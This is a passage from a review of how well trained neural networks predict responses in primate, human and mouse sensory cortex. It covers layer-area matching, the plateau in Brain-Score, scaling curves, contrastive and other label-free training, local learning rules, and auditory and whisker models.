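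The ordering could also arise because later layers and later areas both respond to larger parts of the image. If size alone decided which layer fits best, the match would be little evidence about what the layers compute. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) examined this in V1, using 166 neurons from two macaques and VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers. The fifth layer predicted V1 best, explaining 51.6% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for the first. The score fell steadily after the fifth layer.

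They then rescaled the images before feeding them to the network, which changes how many degrees of visual field each unit covers. The best layer shifted towards the one whose units were about the same size as the V1 neurons' receptive fields (the parts of the visual field that the neurons respond to). But the fifth layer at the original scale still had the highest score overall, although an earlier layer at a coarser scale came close. This points to a modest preference for a particular depth of processing that unit size alone does not explain.

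The V1 result is also a problem for the textbook account of V1 as a bank of edge detectors. The first layer of a trained network resembles such a bank, yet it predicted V1 responses much worse than a layer several steps further on. Cadena and colleagues conclude that a model of V1 needs at least four nonlinear steps. They also trained a network directly on the V1 recordings, and it predicted responses about as well as VGG-19 did. VGG-19's object-recognition features gave no advantage in final accuracy, but they needed only about a fifth of the recordings to reach it.

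Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested whether the match between network depth and visual area holds across datasets. They ranked each network's layers by how well each layer predicted early, middle and high-level visual areas. Two human fMRI datasets produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89. Between human fMRI and macaque electrode recordings, the agreement was 0.54 for early areas, 0.68 for middle ones and 0.83 for high-level ones. Early areas broadly match early layers, but a claim that a specific layer corresponds to V1 or V4 may not hold for another species or recording method.

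### What an untrained network already predicts

Thousands of networks with random filters differed widely in how well they predicted IT, so the architecture must account for part of any score. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, measured networks before and during training. Before training, ResNets and EfficientNets, two families built entirely from convolutions, already predicted neural responses well. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate, scored much lower at that stage, as did ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional family that borrows some of its design from transformers.

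A likely reason is that random local filters, once thresholded and pooled, already behave a little like V1 neurons, and the regression can select the useful ones from thousands.

Training on an unsuitable task adds little to this starting point. When Gokce and Schrimpf trained networks on handwritten digits, the neural scores barely changed. Training on photographs of objects raised the scores most in IT, less in V4 and least in V1 and V2, so a good score in V1 is weaker evidence for the task than a good score in IT. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reaches a related conclusion from human IT, where networks of very different designs did similarly well after fitting. It attributes their success mainly to the deep feedforward hierarchy of local nonlinear filters that they share.

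### The correlation weakens

By 2018, the best computer vision networks classified images much better than those of 2014. AlexNet, which began the deep learning boom, named the right ImageNet category for 58% of images, and the best network that Schrimpf and colleagues tested reached 83%. Across all their networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated with the overall Brain-Score at 0.92, but they found no significant correlation among networks above 70% accuracy.

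Part of that drop is statistical. The accurate networks all had Brain-Scores between roughly 0.52 and 0.56, and a correlation shrinks when the range is narrow and the noise stays the same. But the ranking at the top was also odd. DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 came first, ahead of PNASNet, the most accurate network in the set. PNASNet was considerably worse than the older ResNet-101 at predicting which images people find difficult.

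CORnet-S is a shallow network whose layers feed their output back into themselves, so that it processes an image over several time steps. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues reported in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* that it had the highest Brain-Score of any network at the time, and that this recurrence was the main factor predicting the score across variants of the design. If they were right, the plateau came from using the wrong architecture, and making networks deeper was making them less like the brain.

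### One study finds a reversal

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues compared 104 networks from the Brain-Score website with three sets of IT recordings. In all three, the networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy predicted IT less well than some less accurate networks did.

They then used recordings that show which part of an image drives a neuron. Two monkeys each viewed 14 photographs repeatedly while looking at different points on a grid. This moved each photograph across the neurons' receptive fields and mapped the response to each region. The electrodes were in patches of IT that respond strongly to faces, with about 30 neurons in each of three recordings. The team cut the photographs into small pieces, one for each grid position, and fitted 135 networks to the responses.

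Linsley and colleagues found a limit on how well networks with a given ImageNet accuracy predicted IT. This limit, which they describe as a frontier, was lower for the most accurate networks. That doesn't mean every gain in accuracy makes a network predict IT worse. In their own example, a network with 74.3% accuracy predicted IT as well as one with 84.9%, so the higher accuracy brought no benefit but did no harm. Transformers stayed within the same limit, as did networks trained on larger datasets, without labels, or to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool a network).

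The newest study, by Gokce and colleagues, supports the opposite conclusion, partly using the same recordings. Across several hundred networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated positively with how well they predicted neural responses in every brain region tested. The correlation was 0.83 for the IT recordings that Brain-Score uses, which were also one of the three sets in the 2023 study. In a newer macaque dataset, it was 0.62 for V1, 0.78 for V4 and 0.82 for IT.

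Differences between the networks tested help reconcile these results. The 2023 study used pretrained networks from the internet, most of them accurate and each built differently. The 2026 study used networks trained under controlled conditions, including many that had seen only a handful of images per category and were poor at the task. When Gokce and colleagues kept only networks with more than 40% accuracy, the correlation was still 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet, but that threshold is far below the 70% at which the correlation disappeared in 2018. Their result shows that learning the task greatly improves predictions of visual cortex up to moderate accuracy, and improves them less after that. It doesn't settle whether the trend is flat or slightly downward among the most accurate networks.

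### The scaling curves

Networks from the internet differ in architecture, data and training method all at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In their 2024 study, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves. They used six architecture families and varied the networks' size, in one case from a sixteenth to four times the normal width. They trained the networks on ImageNet or on Ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. They also used subsets as small as one image per category. They tested the networks on V1, V2, V4, IT and human behaviour.

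They summarised the results with curves of the form S = E − A·C^(−α). S is the score as a fraction of the noise ceiling, C is the computation used in training, and E is the level that the score approaches as C grows without limit. With C in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations, the fitted curves were:

- brain areas: S = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16)
- behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06)

Putting numbers into the curves shows how differently they behave. The last row goes beyond the networks that the study trained.

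| Operations used in training | Brain areas | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The first thousandfold increase in computation adds 0.12 to the neural score and the next adds 0.04. The behavioural score keeps improving, but the curve's limit of 1 is not a reliable forecast. Reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations according to the same formula, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested. It is safer to conclude that a network can keep getting closer to human patterns of error while its match to the neural recordings stays the same.

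Adding data helped more than enlarging the networks. Scaling up the networks alone gave an estimated ceiling of 0.44, while scaling up the data gave 0.46 with ImageNet and 0.48 with Ecoset. The best use of ten times the computation was about five times as many training samples and twice as many parameters.

The curves also weakened the case for recurrence. The recurrent network CORnet-S did better than other networks when training data were scarce, but the architectures converged on similar scores as the data grew. In 2026, Gokce and colleagues found that vision transformers could overtake it with enough training. On these tests, a brain-like architecture seems to substitute for training data. The tests average a neuron's response over time, so they may miss what recurrence contributes.

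The 2026 study repeated the analysis on eight datasets: three from macaque electrodes, two from human fMRI, and three from human EEG or its magnetic counterpart, MEG. It reused the earlier networks and added 12 public ones, with up to 846 million parameters and 2.2 billion training images. The scores levelled off on all eight datasets, and the added networks' scores followed curves fitted to the earlier networks alone. RSA and CKA showed the same overall trends, though these were weaker when the networks' features had not first been fitted to the brain data.

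### Why the scores level off

Changing the training images affects how well networks predict neural responses, but it has not removed the ceiling. For the same amount of data, Places365, a collection of scenes, gave lower neural scores than ImageNet or Ecoset, and handwritten digits were nearly useless. But choosing images for their relevance to people raised the estimated ceiling by only 0.02, and training on billions of images from the web did not remove it. The effect of learning from motion is harder to judge. V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, scored close to the other networks in the 2026 comparison, but all eight datasets used still images, so the tests could not measure what a network had learned about movement. Höfling and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 ranked first when people watched videos, which suggests that this limitation matters.

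Naming objects may also be the wrong training goal, but changing the goal without using brain data has not helped much so far. ResNets trained without labels levelled off in the same way as those trained with labels, and so did networks trained to match pictures to captions. Gokce and colleagues therefore took networks already trained to classify images and trained them further to both classify images and predict neural responses.

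Adjusting the networks to fit neural recordings raised their scores, even on datasets they had not been trained on, and shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images removed the benefit. But the gains were tiny. For a small vision transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Gokce and colleagues argue that the plateau reflects a limit of the usual training goals rather than of the architecture alone. The result shows that the same architecture can score slightly higher with different weights from those that task training finds, but a gain of 0.006 leaves most of the gap unexplained. A network adjusted in this way is also no longer purely goal-driven.

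Linsley and colleagues favour the more specific explanation that accurate networks rely on different visual features from those that drive IT. In their maps, IT neurons responded to faces, other objects and the context around a face, whereas the best-fitting units of a highly accurate ResNet responded strongly to the background. A network trained on ImageNet can use the background to identify objects, because an image with grass in it, for example, is more likely to show a cow.

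Their remedy was a training method called the neural harmonizer, which uses about 200,000 images on which people have marked the regions that matter for recognising the object. Training penalises the network when the pixels that most affect its answer differ from the ones that people marked. Six networks trained this way, without any neural data, predicted the IT recordings significantly better than any of the 135 others.

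This is the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, since changing the features changed the score. However, it comes from 28 photographs and from face-preferring patches of IT, and ImageNet has no face category. The harmonized networks also explained only 50 to 60% of the variance. The 2026 study offers a partial check. In it, a ResNet trained against adversarial images, which is another way to stop a network relying on fragile features, beat the standard version. But its advantage was largest where the recordings came mostly from early visual areas, not in IT. The study included no harmonized networks, so the original result still needs a test on larger datasets.

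The recordings may also be too small to show how good the networks are. Correcting for the noise ceiling deals with noise in the responses being predicted, but the regression also needs enough images to find the right weights. Gokce and colleagues found that scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images used for the fit. The number of images had a larger effect than anything else they varied. With the networks unchanged, their fitted curves approach 0.9 or more for the newer macaque dataset, about 0.8 for the larger fMRI dataset, and 1 for the EEG and MEG datasets and the smaller fMRI one.

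A fitting formula that learns which parts of the image each brain area draws on, and shares that information between subjects, also raised the score on the macaque dataset from 0.80 to 0.85 and on the larger fMRI dataset from 0.69 to 0.72. It lowered the score on MEG from 0.45 to 0.41. Both improvements were larger than the gains from training on neural data, which were at most about 0.02 on a single dataset.

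A plateau at 0.48 therefore doesn't show what share of visual cortex networks have captured, because it depends on the areas, the number of images and the fitting method. The forecasts of near-perfect scores warrant the same caution. In one of the EEG datasets, the exponent was about 0.05, so halving the remaining gap would take about a million times as many images.

Small datasets are a less convincing explanation for why networks that do the task better stop predicting visual cortex better. The scores also level off in the newer macaque dataset, where the fit used 22,248 images, about ten times as many as in the original IT benchmark, and networks with very different designs and training still scored similarly. More recordings would probably raise all of those scores together. The harmonizer result is so far the main evidence that a change in training can separate them.

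## Does the network need labels to become brain-like?

Most of the networks described so far learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, and no infant or monkey receives that many labels. In the lecture slides *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System*, Yamins (2025) calls training on labels an "effective proxy, but just obviously deeply wrong". A network trained this way can still be a good model of the adult brain, but goal-driven modelling also offers an explanation of why IT responds as it does, namely that the need to recognise objects shaped it. If IT-like activity could come only from labelled training, that explanation would require labels that animals don't have.

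Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, using a goal computed from the images themselves. Neuroscience papers often call it unsupervised learning. The evidence on whether it produces brain-like networks changed between 2014 and 2021, mainly because the training methods improved.

### Labels seemed necessary in 2014

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 model representations with human fMRI and with recordings from IT in two monkeys. The stimuli were about 90 colour pictures of isolated objects, animals, faces and bodies. The comparison used RSA with no fitted weights.

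The models without labels were a mixed group. Some, such as GIST and SIFT, were image descriptions that engineers had designed by hand. Others, such as HMAX and VisNet, had learned their features from unlabelled images. VisNet is a layered model of the ventral stream that learns with a local rule. Two more models did use labels, but only for 884 images, to learn to tell animate from inanimate things.

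IT groups images by category. Its strongest division is between animate and inanimate things, and it clusters human and animal faces together even when they look very different. None of the unsupervised models reproduced this. Several clustered the human faces, which were mostly frontal and looked alike, but none included the animal faces. AlexNet, trained on the labelled ImageNet photographs, did better, and its last two internal layers came close to the noise ceiling for human IT.

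Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then trained linear classifiers on AlexNet's features to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other images, and bodies from other images. A weighted combination of these classifiers and AlexNet's layers explained the human data up to the noise ceiling. The same procedure failed with the other models' features. They concluded that modelling IT might require intensive training on large sets of labelled images.

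But labels were only one difference between AlexNet and its rivals. AlexNet was also a deep network that had learned from more than a million photographs, while many of the others had learned from none. A fair way to test the effect of labels is to train the same deep network on the same photographs with and without labels, but the methods that made this test informative came later.

### How contrastive learning works

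The most successful of these methods is contrastive learning. It trains a network to recognise that two altered copies of an image came from the same original.

1. Take an image and make two altered copies, for example by cropping it differently, resizing it and shifting its colours.
2. Pass both copies through the network, which turns each into a list of numbers. This list, often 128 numbers long, is a point in a space called the embedding space.
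3. Do the same for many other images.
4. Measure how close the two copies are to each other, compared with how close they are to the other images.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the copies together and move the other images away, then repeat with new images.

A loss function turns step 4 into a single number for training to reduce. Urbach and Schneidman (2025), in *Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks*, use a version that is easy to read. If x and x′ are two versions of the same image and d is the distance between their embeddings,

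L = −log [ exp(−d(x, x′)²/τ) / Σₘ exp(−d(x, xₘ)²/τ) ]

The sum runs over x′ and the other images in the batch, and τ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. We can read the fraction in brackets as the probability of picking x′ as the partner of x. Many methods use the dot product of the two embeddings instead of their squared distance. The two versions are equivalent when every embedding has length 1, because d² is then 2 minus twice the dot product.

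Suppose τ is 0.5, the squared distance from x to its partner is 0.2, and the squared distances to three other images are 1, 1.5 and 2. The probability of picking the partner is 0.77 and the loss is 0.27. If the partner's squared distance were 1, the probability would fall to 0.40 and the loss would rise to 0.92. If the network gave every image the same embedding, the probability would be 0.25 and the loss 1.39. Including the other images prevents this outcome, called collapse, since a network that only had to bring copies together could ignore its input. Some newer methods prevent collapse without comparing x with other images. VICReg, for example, adds a term that keeps the network's outputs varying across images.

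The loss uses no category labels, and it even pushes two photographs of dogs apart. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, give the usual explanation of why categories still emerge. Objects in the same category tend to look alike, so features that distinguish individual images also place images of the same category near each other.

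A method called local aggregation makes use of this. For each image, it finds a set B of background neighbours in the embedding space and a set C of especially close ones, which probably show similar things. It then minimises

L = −log [ P(C ∩ B) / P(B) ]

where P is the probability of identifying the image as a member of the given set. Training therefore moves the image towards its close neighbours and away from the rest of the background set. The method recomputes the neighbours as the network changes, so early groupings based on colour or texture can give way to better ones.

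### One network, different training goals

*Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2019) compares networks trained on different goals by how well each network's best layer predicts the responses of neurons in macaque V4 and IT. It also compares them with a ResNet-18 trained to categorise ImageNet photographs and with an untrained copy. Yamins's slides extend the comparison to V1 and more goals.

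| Training goal | What the network learns to do | Match to macaque cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Compress an image and reconstruct it | Good only in V1 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | Tell the true features of a missing or future part of the input from false ones | Good in V1, moderate in V4 and IT |
| Relative position, colourisation, depth | Work out how two patches are arranged, restore colour, or estimate distance | Good in V4, weaker in IT |
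| Instance recognition, clustering, local aggregation | Arrange many images in an embedding space | Good in V4 and IT |

Local aggregation gave the best results of any training goal in the 2019 study, and it predicted both V4 and IT somewhat better than training with labels did. The middle layers best matched V4 and the late layers best matched IT, as in supervised networks. The full study (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) covers several areas of the ventral stream and reports that the contrastive networks equalled or exceeded the best supervised ones. This comparison, which was missing in 2014, shows that a network can match these recordings just as well without labels.

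Reconstructing an image requires local detail, which may be why an autoencoder is adequate for V1. Predicting IT, however, required a training goal that also made the network good at recognising objects, even though the goal was not recognition itself. This fits the broad relationship between performance and prediction described in the previous section.

Labels still helped the network match behaviour. The local aggregation network's errors resembled those of people and monkeys less than a supervised network's did. Zhuang and colleagues therefore trained it further with labels on 3% of ImageNet, about 36,000 images, a number they consider realistic for a young child. Its errors became much more human-like, though still less so than those of the best supervised networks. The few labels may attach names to a representation that develops mostly without them.

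### Human and mouse visual cortex

Konkle and Alvarez ran a similar test on human fMRI with tighter controls. They trained AlexNet-style networks on ImageNet with and without labels, keeping the architecture and images the same. Training without labels used five altered copies of each image. It pulled each copy's embedding towards the average of the five and away from the 4,096 most recent embeddings stored in memory.

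They then fitted each voxel's responses with a weighted sum of units, and compared the predicted similarities between images with the measured ones. One stimulus set showed eight items in five orientations, and the other showed 72 everyday inanimate objects. The figures are percentages of the explainable variance. The two occipito-temporal regions are successive parts of the later ventral stream.

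| Stimuli and training | Early visual areas | Posterior occipito-temporal cortex | Anterior occipito-temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated items, no labels | 88 | 84 | 94 |
| Rotated items, labels | 82 | 91 | 87 |
| Inanimate objects, no labels | 74 | 47 | 32 |
| Inanimate objects, labels | 65 | 41 | 28 |

The supervised networks never did significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of stimuli mattered far more than the labels. Both kinds of network seem to explain nearly everything in the later region for the rotated items, but they miss about 70% of it for the inanimate objects.

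A classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space was right 37% of the time when the network was trained without labels and 59% of the time when it was trained with them. This gap of more than 20 percentage points made no reliable difference to how well the networks matched the brain. Konkle and Alvarez also found that networks trained with newer, more accurate contrastive methods were no more brain-like. Accuracy and brain prediction are evidently less closely related when networks have different training goals than when they all learn to name objects.

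Konkle and Alvarez's results may differ from Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's 2014 results partly because the two studies compared models with the brain differently. Konkle and Alvarez fitted separate weights for every voxel, which can amplify faint features. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used no fitting in their main comparison, and when they reweighted the older models, they used only one weight for each model and each classifier. Fitting can't be the whole explanation, because Konkle and Alvarez fitted their untrained networks in the same way, and those networks still did clearly worse in the anterior region.

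The categorical structure that the older models lacked also seems to arise without labels. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) found that contrastive networks trained on a rich set of natural images develop units selective for particular categories. This counts against the idea that category selectivity in the brain must come from a built-in or taught preference for those categories.

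In mice, training with labels seems to make the match worse. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Aran Nayebi and colleagues trained networks on many goals, including six contrastive ones, and compared them with recordings from mouse visual areas. Contrastive networks matched the mouse data much better than supervised ones did, and shallow networks with low-resolution input worked best. Sorting images into a thousand object categories, including 90 breeds of dog, would be an unlikely goal for a mouse. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that mouse visual cortex supports many behaviours, such as navigation, rather than mainly categorising objects.

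### How much each ingredient matters

How well a network predicts brain activity depends on its architecture, its training goal, its training images and how researchers fit it to the brain data. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, separated some of these factors using fMRI from 24 people who viewed 62 images. Their nine networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. All nine had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, so the study tests the effects of architecture and training but not whether a network needs labels.

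Storrs and colleagues reduced each layer to the 100 combinations of units that varied most across a separate set of 3,020 photographs. They fitted a weight for each combination and then one for each layer, and tested the result on new images and new people. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Fitting the weights had a larger effect than training, and it made the different architectures perform about equally well. The same networks could also explain V1, with more weight on their early layers.

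Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, applied the same logic to 224 networks and a larger fMRI dataset. They compared networks that differed in only one respect. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain almost equally well. So did networks trained only on images and networks trained to match images with text. Differences in the training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Because the networks' representations clearly differed, Conwell and colleagues suggest that the usual ways of linking models to brains may be too flexible.

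Fitting a network to neural data can reweight its features, so networks trained with and without labels may score equally well even if the two kinds of training emphasise different features.

The training goal still makes some difference, particularly when it discards information that the brain keeps. Contrastive learning rewards a network for ignoring where a crop came from or how its colours have shifted, while IT neurons retain some information about position. Yerxa, Feather and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive-Equivariant self-supervised learning improves alignment with primate visual area IT*, found that preserving information about such changes improves the match to IT. *Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral* (2025) combined contrastive learning with predicting the relative position of image patches. Networks that predicted position better were generally more similar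 to the brain. Both results suggest that standard contrastive learning is too tolerant of changes in the image to fully account for the ventral stream.

### Learning from what children see

Even without labels, training on ImageNet photographs is an implausible model of how children learn to see. The photographs are separate images, mostly well framed, whereas a child sees a few rooms and the same few people in a continuous, often blurred view.

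In 2021, Zhuang and colleagues trained contrastive networks on video from head-mounted cameras worn by three children between about 6 and 32 months old. Video offers a natural substitute for artificial cropping, because successive frames usually show the same things from slightly different views. The researchers report that the networks still developed brain-like representations, although the footage was noisy and limited.

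The same kind of footage has produced weaker results on visual tasks. Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, and the best averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained network. Some of the deficit may come from how researchers use the video. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* found that networks recognised objects better when their training video followed the toddlers' actual eye movements than when it followed random eye movements or none. A head camera alone doesn't record where in the scene the child was looking.

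Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, changed the training goal instead. Their network, BabyZWM, learned from 868 hours of video from 34 children aged about 5 months to 5 years, roughly three months of waking life. It receives one whole video frame and a random 10% of the patches of another frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It is trained to fill in the rest of the second frame by minimizing the squared pixel error. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly show how things have moved.

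Aw and colleagues compared the network with human fMRI and macaque recordings. Early layers reached the noise ceiling in early visual areas, and deeper layers reached it in later areas. They also measured how much each method's score fell when the same architecture was trained on the children's video instead of its usual data. In higher visual areas, the peak score fell by 10.4% for V-JEPA 2, a video network that predicts missing features rather than pixels, and by 2.1% and 1.5% for the smaller and larger versions of the new method. V-JEPA 2's drop grew from 3.4% in V1 to 16.2% in high ventral areas, so training on everyday visual experience seems to affect the later stages of this kind of network most.

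This is good evidence that realistic visual experience can be enough to produce activity that predicts adult cortex, but less direct evidence about development. During training, BabyZWM came to predict V1 early and higher areas later, and visual cortex may mature in a similar order. However, the brain recordings came from adults. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that detailed data from children's brains are scarce, and the model's training order can't yet be checked against the same measurements in infants.

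### Learning without a global error signal

Backpropagation also makes it harder to treat training as a model of learning, because it changes a weight near the input according to that weight's effect many layers later. A local learning rule, by contrast, uses only signals available near the connection it changes.

*Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) tested a form of local learning based on predictive coding. In this theory, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, and learning reduces the errors in those predictions. Earlier predictive-coding networks had matched the brain poorly. PredNet, the best known, predicts upcoming video frames but trains with error signals that cross its levels.

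Gütlin and colleagues built a stack of recurrent networks in which each level predicts its own future input. A contrastive loss trains each level to distinguish the correct future input from incorrect ones. In the main version, no error signal passes between levels. Training still computes gradients within each level, so the learning rule is local to a level rather than to a single synapse.

The team trained the networks on natural video and compared them with seven visual regions' fMRI responses to 515 images, using RSA with fitted weights. The main version significantly beat two supervised networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, in 7 of 14 comparisons, and neither significantly beat it in any. All the trained versions beat PredNet in every region.

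The strong score shows that a network can match the brain about as well as established networks without passing error signals between levels. It doesn't favour the local rule over backpropagation, because control versions of the same network that let error signals cross levels also did well, beating the supervised networks in 16 of 28 comparisons and losing in 2.

A more specific test gave some support to local learning. Gütlin and colleagues measured how much brain activity the top-down predictions explained that the bottom-up features did not. The locally trained version's predictions added at least as much as the backpropagation version's in every region, and significantly more in three. By contrast, versions that subtracted the predictions from the incoming signal, as classic predictive coding proposes, did well in early visual cortex but much worse in higher areas.

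Other work removes different biologically implausible features. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) trained a network's layers one at a time without labels and obtained a better model of V2. Urbach and Schneidman trained groups of about ten small networks that shared no weights, each of which saw one fixed, small part of the image. Training pushed the networks in a group toward a common representation of the whole image. When each network saw only a small part of the image, simple classifiers could read object categories from these networks about as well as from supervised ones. The experiment did not test whether the networks predict responses in visual cortex.

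### What equal scores leave open

A single network that matches IT after training without labels is enough to show that the match doesn't require them. It is harder to find out how the brain learns, because networks trained to name objects, tell images apart, fill in pixels, or predict the next input level by level have all scored highly. These goals would make very different demands on a developing brain, but a score computed from adult recordings hardly distinguishes them. Konkle and Alvarez therefore present their networks as "computational existence proofs" of what a system can learn from images, not as direct models of the brain.

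Low scores are also hard to interpret, because they are evidence against a particular network but only weak evidence against the theory that inspired it. In 2014, the evidence suggested that unsupervised learning could not explain IT, and until recently PredNet's results made predictive coding look like a poor model of visual cortex. In both cases, a better network with the same general kind of goal later did well.

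It may be possible to tell apart training goals that lead to similar end states by how networks change as they learn. Chengxu Zhuang's dissertation, *Neural network models of visual learning* (2022), proposes two tests of how well unsupervised networks predict changes in human vision, one over the course of an experiment and one over a lifetime. Networks that scored high on standard tests differed on these, and some design choices improved the match to human learning. An equivalent test in the brain would involve recording from the same visual areas repeatedly as an animal grows up and comparing each stage with a network trained on what that animal had seen.

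## Does the method work for hearing, touch and limb position?

Neuroscientists knew that the ventral stream has successive stages and supports object recognition long before anyone compared it with a trained network. Kell and McDermott point out in *Deep neural network models of sensory systems* that the match between layers and visual areas was therefore mostly a check on the method. The organisation of the other senses is less settled. If the method works for them, researchers could use it to find out how a sensory area is organised, and perhaps what the area is for.

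### Words and musical genres

Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, trained a convolutional network on two tasks that people do by ear. One was to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip of speech against background noise, from about 600 options. The other was to identify the genre of a piece of music. A hand-designed model of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates frequencies, first converts the sound into a map of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. The network takes this map as its input.

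The team searched over the number of layers, the size of the filters and the placement of pooling, and chose an architecture only for its performance on the speech and music tasks. When they varied how many layers the two tasks shared, they found that the tasks could share roughly the first half of the network without any loss of accuracy, so the final design splits into two branches after that. Human fMRI had already suggested that speech and music have separate pathways beyond primary auditory cortex, the first cortical stage of hearing. The pathways may separate because sharing later stages would reduce accuracy, provided that the brain also has to do both tasks well with a limited number of neurons.

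Kell and colleagues tested people and the network on the same word task in 21 conditions, with speech either in quiet or in one of four kinds of background at five noise levels each. The conditions that were hard for people were also hard for the network, although nobody had fitted it to human answers. Kell and McDermott suggest that the network may process sound as people do, or that any system that recognises speech this well may struggle in the same kinds of noise. They could not tell which explanation was right, because no other type of model performed at human level. McDermott (2021) later reported that auditory networks behave like people only when they learn natural tasks from natural sounds through a realistic simulated cochlea. Degrading that cochlea reproduced features of human hearing loss.

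Eight people listened to 165 short natural sounds during fMRI, and the network predicted responses in their auditory cortex substantially better than a standard model built from hand-designed filters. Its intermediate layers best predicted voxels around primary auditory cortex, and its deeper layers best predicted non-primary regions. Networks with the same architecture and random weights did not show this division, so it can't be due only to deeper units covering longer stretches of sound. This is evidence that human auditory cortex has at least two stages, which was less well established than the existence of stages in the ventral stream. It doesn't show that one region sends its output to the other, since fMRI responses to sounds alone can't reveal that.

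### Some audio networks predict cortex badly

Kell and colleagues studied one class of network and one pair of tasks. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 networks with brain responses to the same 165 sounds, recorded from the original eight listeners and 20 new ones. Nine were public networks built for jobs such as transcribing speech, removing noise or captioning sounds. The team trained the other ten, using a nine-layer architecture similar to Kell and colleagues' 2018 network and a 50-layer ResNet. They trained a separate copy of each architecture to recognise words, speakers, everyday sounds, musical genres, or the first three together.

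All ten of the team's networks predicted cortical responses better than the hand-designed filters, but only about half of the public ones did. Some public networks scored far below the filters even though they had learned from large datasets and were good at their own tasks. They differed in architecture, task and training data all at once, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Most of the 19 networks still reproduced the 2018 division between middle and deep layers.

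Tuckute and colleagues tested whether training mattered by shuffling the weights within each layer of every network. This destroys what the network has learned but keeps its architecture and its mix of large and small weights. None of the shuffled networks beat the filters.

Training helped most with the more specialised responses. An earlier analysis had divided the activity of auditory cortex into six components. Some mainly follow simple properties such as frequency, while others respond selectively to pitch, speech or music. The shuffled networks predicted the frequency components fairly well, probably because the cochlear model already separates frequencies, but they did much worse on the pitch, speech and music components. The best trained network explained 61% to 88% of the variance, depending on the component. It explained about half of the variation in the speech component's response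 to different speech sounds, so it captured more than the difference between speech and other sounds.

Networks trained to recognise speech in noise predicted brain responses better than networks trained in quiet. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that the need to hear in noise has similarly shaped auditory cortex. Among the four tasks, genre recognition gave the worst predictions, and training on three tasks together gave the best. This is more consistent with an auditory cortex that serves many purposes than with one built around a single task.

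RSA ranked the networks in much the same order as regression did, but it made them look worse, with scores well below the noise ceiling and not much higher than those of the filters. Features in natural sounds also tend to occur together, so a network can predict a voxel's response from features that the brain doesn't use. Networks can respond almost identically to two sounds that people hear as quite different, so such pairs provide a stricter test.

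As in vision, networks don't seem to need labels to model the brain's responses to speech. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* compared speech networks with activity from the auditory nerve up to speech cortex. Networks trained without labels matched this activity at least as well as networks trained with them.

### Simulated whiskers

Rodents feel objects with their whiskers, which have sensors only at the base. In 2017, Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on a large set of simulated whisker signals but did not compare the networks with the brain. Trinity Chung, Aran Nayebi and colleagues made that comparison in *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain*, using an improved simulation. They adapted a physics simulation of a rat's whiskers to the 30 whiskers of a mouse,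 modelling each whisker as a chain of stiff segments joined by springs. They swept the 9,981 virtual objects from the 2017 study past the whiskers at various speeds, heights, angles and distances, and used the resulting forces and torques as the networks' input.

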